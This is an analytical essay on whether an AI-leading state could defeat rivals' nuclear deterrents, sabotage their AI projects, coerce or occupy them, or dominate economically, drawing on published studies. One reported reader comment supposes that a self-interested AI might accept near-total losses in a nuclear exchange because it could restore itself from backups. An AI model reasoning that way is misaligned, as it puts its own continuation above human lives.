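A weaker state with nuclear weapons can probably deter an AI leader, unless the leader becomes almost certain that it could destroy or intercept all of those weapons. The weaker state doesn't need a working defense if, after an attack, it would still have enough weapons to destroy several of the leader's cities.

To deter an AI leader by threatening nuclear retaliation, a weaker state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Some of its weapons have to survive, someone has to be able to order their launch, and the attacker has to believe that they would. Better AI could help the leader find the weaker state's submarines and intercept its warheads.

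### How certain an attacker would have to be

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the condition under which a nuclear first strike pays. Rearranged slightly, it is

*πV* > (1 − *π*)*D* + *I*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the whole arsenal, *V* is what the attacker gains by doing so, *D* is the cost of retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of striking. If *V* is 10, *D* is 100 and *I* is 0, the strike pays only when *π* is greater than 100/110, or about 91 percent. If retaliation would be ten times worse, the threshold rises to 99 percent.

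The more targets an attacker must destroy, the harder it is to be confident of destroying them all. Suppose the defender has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of sinking all 12 is only 54 percent. If success would gain it 10 and failure would lose it 100, its expected gain is 5.4 and its expected loss is 46. To break even, it would need a 91 percent chance of sinking all 12, which requires a 99.2 percent chance against each submarine.

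A single breakthrough in detection would break the assumption that the chances of finding each submarine are independent. For example, a new satellite radar might have a 95 percent chance of revealing every submarine and a 5 percent chance of revealing none, because its designers may have misjudged how wakes behave in rough water. The attacker's chance of finding all 12 submarines would then be 95 percent, the same as its chance of finding any particular one. That would make the strike worthwhile, and 12 submarines would protect a country no better than one.

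A state can guard against this by hiding its weapons in different ways. If the attacker also needs a separate, equally likely breakthrough to find missile trucks in tunnels, its overall chance of success falls to about 90 percent and the strike is no longer quite worthwhile.

The threshold also depends on what the attacker fears. Tan's condition assumes that a state that holds back stays safe. If the state expects to lose 50 by waiting, because it thinks its rival is about to strike, the threshold falls from 91 percent to about 45. A ruler who cared less about the country's cities, and put the loss from retaliation at 20, would strike at 67 percent. A reader commenting on the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI acting for itself might accept the loss of 99 percent of its side, since it could restore itself from backups.

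### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani expect deterrence to hold, partly because an attacker would struggle to find all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean is noisy and getting noisier as shipping traffic grows. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker that missed one submarine could face as many as 200 warheads.

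AI might pick out faint traces of a submarine by combining data from thousands of sensors. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that these obstacles have remained because overcoming them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites that use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

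Lidar needs clear weather, and clouds cover most of the ocean at any given time, so satellites alone are unlikely to find every submarine at once. But a drone that started following a submarine on a clear day could keep following it under cloud. The plan therefore depends heavily on drones operating alone for long periods, which they can't yet do well.

Pimpale recounts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in the 1980s the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. A secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. This history supports Pimpale's view of what technology can do, but the United States did not attack, which supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view that leaders are reluctant to use it.

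Missile trucks may be easier for AI to find. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures to train an AI on. But countermeasures are cheap. Crews can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. Driving faster also enlarges the area an attacker has to search.

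These measures help only if the missile trucks are out on the road. Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, and most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. If three submarines are at sea instead of 12, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one has an 86 percent chance of destroying them all. A government could keep more of its forces on patrol, but that is expensive, and forces on constant alert are more likely to start a war by accident.

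### Stopping the order to fire

A state can't hide its missile silos, but it can launch the missiles before an attack arrives. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. But a submarine near the coast could hit targets 2,000 kilometers away in 10 minutes.

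A cyberattack could add to the delay. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this the most plausible way to disable a country's response, since the networks that carry launch orders probably have flaws. Even a few hours of confusion might give the attacker time to hunt down the remaining launchers and submarines. But the attacker can't rehearse against the real network without risking war, so it would have to rely on software it had never fully tested, and it could lose its own cities if that software failed.

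Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that nuclear weapons themselves aren't connected to networks and can run on technology from the 1950s. If drone assassination became a serious danger, a government could also authorize more people to launch. Britain already gives its submarine commanders sealed instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

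All these remedies make retaliation more certain, but they also make accidental war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that as disarming attacks become more feasible, nuclear powers will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. An officer who has ten minutes to decide, rather than an hour, may not be able to wait to see whether a radar signal is a flock of birds.

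This danger exists even if AI can't disarm anyone, because governments will react to the possibility that it could. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more weapons to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defense could make up for an imperfect first strike, but current US interceptors could not stop all the warheads from even one surviving submarine. The United States has 44 interceptors designed for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If each engaged a different warhead, they would stop about 24. If the submarine carried 200 warheads, about 176 would get through.

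Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, a country could afford to build more interceptors than its rival builds missiles.

Pimpale's evidence doesn't support a fall that large. He relies on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between half and two thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. Even a tenfold fall would require much cheaper production, and the illustration assumes a hundredfold fall. He does show that some components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although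 its parts may cost only a few thousand. Automating office work alone could therefore make interceptors much cheaper, but probably not 100 times cheaper.

Interceptors in orbit also can't hover over North Korea, so most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer of the faster modern types. That is far too few to stop a full Russian attack, but it might be enough after a first strike had destroyed nearly the whole arsenal, which is how Pimpale imagines the system being used.

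Even then, interception would have to be almost perfect. If a shield stopped 99 percent of warheads, the chance that none of 200 got through would be only about 13 percent. The defender could also avoid the shield with stealth bombers or coastal torpedoes, or by smuggling bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Goldstein and Salib describe a still more desperate option that no missile shield could stop, in which a state threatens to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and perhaps cause a nuclear winter.

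### Whether the defender has time to respond

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that much depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states will go through periods when their weapons are vulnerable and their rivals know it.

Major weapons take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could prepare a disarming strike in two to five years. A rival would not have time to build new submarines, but it might have time to dig tunnels, deploy decoys and increase patrols.

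The attacker also has to build things, and rivals could watch much of the construction. The Trump administration itself estimated that its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years. Winter-Levy pointed out that AI used to analyze existing intelligence would be much harder to notice. A state would therefore probably see a huge shield being built, but it might discover too late that its launchers had become easy to find.

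Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined rivals' deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or interfere before the leader had won. The two conditions are connected because slower progress would give rivals more time to protect their weapons.

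*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a weaker state time, which fits the evidence better than a flat prediction that deterrence will hold or fail. China has its own AI industry and could use the time to improve its AI and protect its arsenal. Russia has a huge arsenal but little domestic AI, so it could do less with the time. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and fewer ways to hide them, so they are easier to disarm.

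Winter-Levy and Lalwani are most persuasive about an actual first strike. A president would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting that an AI system that had never been fully tested had found every target. Pimpale's warning is harder to dismiss for bargaining. He thinks a state known to be able to disarm its rival would have enormous leverage even if it never struck. A rival that was only 60 percent sure some of its weapons would survive might give way in a crisis where it would otherwise have stood firm.

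### Demands too small to answer

An AI leader might also avoid provoking retaliation by taking what it wants in steps too small to fight over, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls salami-slicing. The leader could build up its conventional forces around Taiwan until China's leaders believed a war there was hopeless, or damage a rival's industry with small cyberattacks it could plausibly deny.

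For example, if a nuclear war would do the weaker state 100 units of harm and giving in to a demand does it 3, then each time it faces a demand, giving in looks better than fighting. But after 40 demands it has suffered 120 units of harm, more than the war would have done. It could avoid this only by treating some small demand as the start of the whole series, and by convincing the leader that it would do so.

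The leader can't tell which step would provoke retaliation, though, because governments sometimes tolerate great losses and sometimes react violently to an insult. AI might help the leader predict a rival's decisions or flood the rival's officials with propaganda, but officials with AI advisers of their own would be harder to manipulate. The leader also has to keep each step fairly small, since nobody could mistake an invasion for a minor dispute.

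### Threatening the AI project itself

A weaker state that expects to lose its deterrent might try to stop the AI that threatens it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing data centers.

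*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy targets. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This would help a country such as Russia, which could damage a rival's AI projects without building the best AI itself.

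Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because sabotage comes before the AI is finished, while nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. RAND researcher Michael Mazarr objects to the comparison for this reason in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

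The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) classes sabotage of AI projects as deterrence by denial rather than punishment, but gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would set projects back enough to deter. Developers can restore a spoiled model from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games the institute describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both keep making progress, but more slowly.

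Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys the project, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still steer developers away from the riskiest methods and force them to spend money on protection. Delaying a rival's project could also help a weaker state even if it deterred nobody, since two extra years might be enough to dig tunnels for its missile trucks.

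The threat also needs a clear trigger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows that a nuclear attack triggers retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja propose acting when a huge number of AI systems begin developing the next generation without human help. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that the fully automated stage might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

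They also argue that a vague trigger can work, since American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but haven't said how destructive it would have to be. But everyone can see when a cyberattack has taken down an electricity grid, whereas a foreign government may not be able to tell whether people or AI are running the research inside a data center. It could therefore attack too early or too late.

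The threat may not be believable either. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think a desperate state might still try a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited. They conclude that espionage creates a dilemma for the leader, because rivals can keep up if they can steal its research but have more reason to attack if they can't.

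### Why the danger of AI may not restrain the leader

Tan's model suggests that fear of losing control of AI won't restrain states as fear of retaliation did in the Cold War, though some people hope it will. In a nuclear standoff, a state can avoid the harm *D* by holding back, so a larger *D* makes it more cautious. In an AI race, a rival's uncontrolled AI would harm everyone, including a state that held back. The expected harm, (1 − *π*)*D*, where *π* is now the chance that the AI is safe, is the same whether a state deploys first or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two options.

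Suppose the AI is worth 10, has a 50 percent chance of being safe and costs 1 to deploy. If the winner takes everything, deploying first yields 5 − 1 = 4 more than following, whether a disaster would cause a loss of 100 or 10,000.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy the AI anyway, at the same level of risk. If each state would hold back as long as the other did, *D* would matter again. Katzke and Futerman believe that states are in this second situation, which they call a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint to a race, but races if it expects the other to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's result is therefore a warning about a race already under way between states that can't verify each other's actions.

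*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a way to provide some of that assurance. Safeguards built into AI hardware might let a leader show that its projects won't undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, even if the balance of power shifts. A weaker state would gain a lot from this, but the leader would have to agree to it. Pimpale thinks a leader would have no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only its rival.

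### Preparing to withstand a rival's lead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) offers an alternative to both racing and sabotage. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. If a country can withstand whatever its rival builds, neither side has as much to gain from attacking early. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

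Mazarr similarly recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and hide, disperse and defend their own AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. If it emerged suddenly instead, as Katzke and Futerman's first condition requires, these protections might not be ready in time.

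MAIM and Rideout give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, because a bid for dominance is riskier when the project remains vulnerable. Mazarr wants them protected so that nobody is tempted to strike. A weaker state would have reason to prefer that the leader's data centers stay vulnerable if sabotage were its only hope of stopping the leader, but it would have less to fear from well-protected data centers if its own nuclear weapons were secure.

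Rideout is also a strategy for a country at or near the frontier. A poorer state can copy parts of it, such as backup communications and dispersed forces, but probably can't develop a counter to each new weapon the leader produces.

### What remains for states without nuclear weapons

States without nuclear weapons are the most exposed to an AI leader. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. The American nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If nuclear deterrence survives, an AI leader may leave nuclear powers' territory alone and use its stronger conventional forces elsewhere.

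A non-nuclear state can rely on a nuclear-armed ally to retaliate on its behalf. NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But the ally would risk its own cities by defending another country, and Pimpale considers it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would honor the NATO promise even if China attacked the United States. The protection also fails if AI makes the ally's arsenal vulnerable.

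*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions engineered disease as another possible deterrent. A contagious pathogen would probably kill the weaker state's own people too, which makes the threat hard to believe. Every government that kept one ready would also add to the risk of an accidental release.

Cyberattacks are a less extreme form of punishment. Even a country with mediocre AI could hurt the leader this way, because the leader's water and power companies may be slow to fix known security flaws. But under the first-strike condition, if retaliation would do the leader only 2 units of harm, an attack that gains 10 units is worthwhile once the leader has a 17 percent chance of preventing the retaliation. If the attack gains only 0.1 units, the leader needs a 95 percent chance. Threatening blackouts might therefore deter the leader from seizing a country's fishing grounds, but it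 probably wouldn't deter the leader from ending that country's independence.

A few non-nuclear countries could retaliate by withholding something valuable. The Netherlands is home to the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and an AI leader that depends on those machines has a reason not to attack. That protection would disappear if the leader learned to build the machines itself.

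## Does breaking a rival's defenses let the leader impose its will?

Breaking a rival's defenses lets the leader destroy things, but it doesn't ensure that the rival's government will obey or that its people will cooperate. In 1991, for example, an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. In 2003, the United States took Baghdad in three weeks and then spent years fighting insurgents.

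How much control an AI leader needs over a rival depends on its goal. It might stop the rival's AI project by repeatedly destroying data centers. To change the rival's laws, it needs a government that obeys it, and to collect taxes from 50 million people, it has to control them for years.

### Why threats need promises

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which tries to make an opponent do something, such as give up territory. Scholars generally think compellence is harder, and *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects their reasons. To compel an opponent, a state has to make the first move instead of waiting, as it can with deterrence. The target also has to back down in public, which is humiliating and may invite another demand.

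Schelling also pointed out that a threat works only if the target expects to be safe once it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power strengthens a state's threats but weakens its promise to spare a target that complies, because a state that can win easily can come back later and demand more.

Suppose a country would lose 10 units by giving in to a demand and 40 by resisting. Giving in might also lead to later demands that would take another 50, while resisting would settle the matter. The country should give in if it expects no later demands, but it would expect to lose less by resisting if it thinks they are more than 60 percent likely. A stronger leader can raise the loss from resisting above 40, but its strength may also make later demands seem larger and more likely.

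In 1939, the Soviet Union threatened Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. The three Baltic states accepted Soviet military bases, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following year. Finland refused the Soviet demands, fought, lost about a tenth of its territory and stayed independent.

### What happened when strong states made threats

Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force. The targets complied fully in 87 of them, or 41 percent, and stronger states succeeded less often than weaker ones.

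| Who made the threat | Cases | Target complied fully |
|---|---|---|
| A state with higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| A state with lower military spending than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| A nuclear state threatening a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18.2% |
| All cases without that nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains this pattern by the target's concern for its reputation. A weak state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to discourage further demands. The strong state could overcome this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems that make this difficult. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the target resists because it expects more demands whatever it does. Their explanation fits an AI leader better, since a reputation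 for toughness is of little use against an opponent that can win every time.

Power may still be useful despite these success rates, because strong states may demand more. In a hypothetical example from a critique on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, strong states ask for 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states ask for 30 percent. If targets accept half of each group's demands, both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states gain an average of 45 percent and the weak states 15 percent.

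Sechser's data also leave out threats made during a war, so they show how states respond before their defenses are broken. A government that has already lost its army may be more willing to give in. A strong state can still get what it wants after its threat fails. Iraq rejected the demand to leave Kuwait, so the case counts as a failure, but the coalition then drove Iraqi forces out.

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory with an experiment on 1,028 Americans in 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied whether China was militarily superior in the region and whether it had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam. Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the promise less believable, by about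 0.2. Overall, superiority made participants less willing to resist. A record of keeping the agreement also made them less willing to resist, by about 13 percent, and did not weaken the threat.

In this experiment, power helped the state making the demand, but it also damaged trust, which reduced the benefit. The survey respondents were members of the public, who may not react as a threatened government would. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Goliath's curse is strong enough to cancel out an overwhelming military advantage.

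### Nuclear threats and surprise

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that gives one state overwhelming destructive power. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) uses the same collection of threats but counts a threat as successful only if the challenger got everything it demanded without using force. Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other states. The difference was not statistically significant after accounting for factors such as conventional strength and the stakes, so nuclear weapons didn't clearly hurt a challenger's chances, but there was no sign that they helped.

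One possible explanation is that nuclear states made threats only in the hardest disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little support for this. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. In 1968, the United States couldn't make North Korea return a captured ship, the USS *Pueblo*, although North Korea would have lost little by returning it.

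Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for taking things, and that a state that used them over a modest dispute would face a severe international backlash. This applies less to AI, because a leader that could switch off one port or disable one air base could plausibly carry out a threat to do so. But conventional armies can also make limited threats, and in Sechser's data, threats by the states with bigger military budgets still failed almost two thirds of the time.

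Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that most of these cases had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten real attempts at nuclear compellence since 1945, of which about 30 percent succeeded. They also distinguish threats a target could foresee from those that surprise it. A government that stays in a dispute despite expecting a nuclear threat is probably determined to resist, whereas one that learns of a new weapon in the middle of a war has to reconsider its position, as Japan did in 1945.

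An AI leader could have the advantage of surprise, since its rivals may not know what its systems can do. The evidence that surprise helps a leader impose its will is thin, though. Japan surrendered after both two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, so nobody can isolate the effect of surprise.

Some capabilities also can't support a continuing threat, even though the leader could use them once. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that work only while secret. If the leader proves that it can shut down a rival's air defenses through a software flaw, for example, the rival can look for the flaw or disconnect the system.

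### How a leader could make its promises believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack before the AI is ready. A leader that wants a rival to accept a demand has the same problem, because it has to convince the rival that a much worse demand won't follow.

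Patell and Guest describe two difficulties. First, AI might make the leader so powerful that penalties that look large today would no longer matter to it. Second, intentions change. A sincere president may have an insincere successor, or may become more ambitious once domination is possible.

Sacrifices meant to show goodwill don't solve either problem. Suppose an aggressive leader values domination at 1,000. It would give up 50 to show goodwill, wait until it was strong enough and then break its word, for a net gain of 950. Rivals can't learn much from the sacrifice because an aggressive leader would make it too.

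A deposit that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise is more useful, because it reduces what the leader gains by cheating. But to restrain this leader, the deposit would have to be worth more than 1,000 and be held where the leader couldn't seize it. The threat of a damaged reputation works similarly, but a state that dominates all others may not care what they think.

The leader could also try to make domination impossible by having developers train their AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help attack them. Patell and Guest note that nobody can yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the leader had no secret AI without these limits, and that its AI wouldn't help build a successor that lacked them. Even a harmless-looking research system might invent something with military uses.

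They conclude that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be, particularly if rivals aren't sure that the leader could or would dominate them. A rival that expects to catch up in five years only needs a promise that lasts that long. The leader doesn't need complete trust either. In the earlier example, it only has to persuade the country that later demands are less than 60 percent likely. Before Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, it received assurances that the United States wouldn't seek to overthrow its government. The United States intervened against that government in 2011, which probably makes the next such promise harder to believe.

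### How many people an occupation takes

If the rival's government won't obey the leader, or its people won't obey their government, the leader may have to control the population directly. Military planners often use a figure of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 50 million, that is one million personnel.

Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) is the usual source for the guideline of 20 to 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents, but it gives a range of historical examples and no fixed rule. Goode's *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (2010) traces how American military doctrine came to recommend that ratio, apparently from Quinlivan's figures for Malaya and Northern Ireland and later figures for Bosnia and Kosovo. The ratios in other cases were very different.

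| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 people | The same ratio in a country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after the Second World War | 2.2 | 110,000 |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 | 285,000 |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 1 million |
| Algeria under France, at its peak | Nearly 60 | Nearly 3 million |
| Chechnya, 2003 | More than 150 | More than 7.5 million |

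Goode says the German figure was low because the Germans had been thoroughly defeated and offered almost no resistance. An occupier could therefore need 110,000 police or several million soldiers for the same country, depending on how many of its people fight back. Even a large force doesn't guarantee success. France won militarily in Algeria but still had to grant it independence.

Historians and analysts dispute the basis of the planning figure. McGrath argues in *Troop Density* that it rests on questionable assumptions. The Dupuy Institute, a military research organization, analyzed 83 conflicts and found that outcomes correlated with the number of troops per insurgent, and that governments with more than ten nearly always won. By that measure, a million troops would be enough against up to 100,000 insurgents, and an occupier facing only 5,000 would need far fewer troops. Quinlivan, however,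 thought the number of insurgents mattered little, because most of the force has to protect and control the rest of the population.

An occupier also needs more soldiers than it has in the country. Quinlivan calculates that if soldiers serve six months and then spend two years at home, only a fifth of the force can be deployed at once. Keeping a million foreign troops in place would therefore take five million. Occupiers usually reduce this burden by recruiting local people. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time personnel were police. Local recruitment works only if enough people are willing to serve.

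### Would AI make control cheap?

AI could replace much of this labor. Drones could patrol roads, robots could guard buildings, and software could translate conversations, search records and run a tax office. Unlike troops, machines wouldn't have to be rotated out after six months. If machines did 90 percent of the work, an occupation that needs a million people would need 100,000.

Earlier machines may have made it harder for states to impose their will. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) finds that states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth, and it attributes the decline to mechanization. It argues that soldiers who travel in vehicles learn less from the people around them, so they have more trouble telling insurgents from everyone else. The study covered 286 insurgencies since 1800, according to the blog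 post *Human Endeavor of War* (2009).

Later research complicates this account. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl 2023) found no relationship between mechanization and civilian deaths in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, though mechanized armies might be expected to kill more civilians if they know less about whom to attack. Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq and concluded that both equipment and the way commanders use their forces matter.

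An army of robots would have even less contact with local people than an army in trucks. But it may not need that contact, because AI can use data from phones, cameras and payments to identify who is organizing resistance. If so, AI would remove the weakness that Lyall and Wilson identified. This surveillance would be most effective in a country with working networks, and a leader that won by destroying those networks would have to rebuild them first. Resisters could also leave their phones at home, damage cameras and use AI of their own.

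The hardest part of an occupation to automate may be getting people to do useful work. A robot can keep an engineer inside a factory, but it can't easily tell whether the engineer is working slowly on purpose. An AI that could tell would probably also be able to do much of the engineer's job, so the leader would no longer need the engineer's cooperation. Today's AI would help an occupier but wouldn't replace most of its soldiers. AI that could run an economy with few workers would take away two of the main ways conquered people have made occupation difficult, strikes and noncooperation.

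### Does conquest pay?

Even without AI, conquest has sometimes been profitable. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi Germany's in Western Europe and the Soviet Union's in Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from them. Modern economies produce a large surplus to take, and most people will work for an occupier if resistance is dangerous and they can't count on others to join in.

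This finding conflicts with a common belief that modern wealth depends too much on skill and goodwill for anyone to seize it. But the finding applies to conquerors who were willing to use terror, and a government that answers to voters may not be willing to do so.

Whether conquest pays depends on how much people resist. Suppose the conquered country has 50 million people and an economy of $2 trillion a year, and the conqueror can take a quarter of that, or $500 billion. If each member of the occupying force costs $100,000 a year, a force of one million costs $100 billion and the conqueror makes a large profit. At Chechnya's ratio of occupiers to residents, the force would cost at least $750 billion and the conqueror would lose money. If AI cut the cost of control by 90 percent, conquest would pay in both cases.

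Automated control could make conquest attractive even where people resist fiercely and never become loyal, as long as suppressing them costs less than the conqueror gains from ruling them.

### When the leader only wants to stop rivals' AI

A leader might not want to rule anyone. Pimpale argues that an actor that can permanently stop its rivals' technological development while continuing its own will eventually dominate the world. He therefore defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to halt rivals while still advancing, and a plausible willingness to use that ability. By this definition, the leader doesn't need to occupy a rival's territory. It might destroy the largest data centers and advanced chip factories, and strike again whenever the rival rebuilt them.

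Pimpale cites the early Cold War as a precedent, when some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a usable nuclear arsenal. President Eisenhower rejected such a war because it would kill too many people, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Precise attacks on data centers would kill far fewer people, so this objection might not restrain an AI leader, though the risk of retaliation still might.

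A leader would find it hard to make a rival give up advanced AI, even if the rival could keep its territory and government, because the rival would lose its best chance of resisting whatever the leader demands next. Goliath's curse implies that governments should be most reluctant to make this kind of concession. In 1998, Iraq rejected an American and British demand to readmit weapons inspectors, despite the threat of force.

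The leader may therefore have to use force, and the number of sites it must control could grow over time. Suppose that 20 huge data centers are the only places where a rival could build dangerous AI, and that the computing power required halves every year. After four years, the rival could do the same work at 320 sites, each a sixteenth of the size. Satellites can find a huge data center but may not be able to tell a small one from an ordinary warehouse. The leader would then need inspectors inside the country, who could work only if the rival's government cooperated or the leader occupied the country after all.

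## Could a leader dominate without attacking anyone?

A leader could dominate without attacking anyone if its economy outgrew the rest of the world's. It would need a large growth advantage for many years, and it would probably have to stop others from copying its technology. Even perfect defenses against armies, hackers and diseases can't stop another country from becoming a hundred times richer, buying up local companies, supplying technology that nobody can do without or winning over voters. If any of these brings control, the offense-defense balance doesn't determine who holds power.

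### Thirty percent against three

Suppose AI lets one country's economy grow by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world's grows by 3 percent. The leader starts with 25 percent of world output, about the American share today.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 93 | 87 | 52% |
| 10 | 345 | 101 | 77% |
| 20 | 4,751 | 135 | 97% |

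In this example, the leader takes nothing from anyone. After 20 years, the other countries produce 81 percent more than they did at the start, but they have almost no economic weight.

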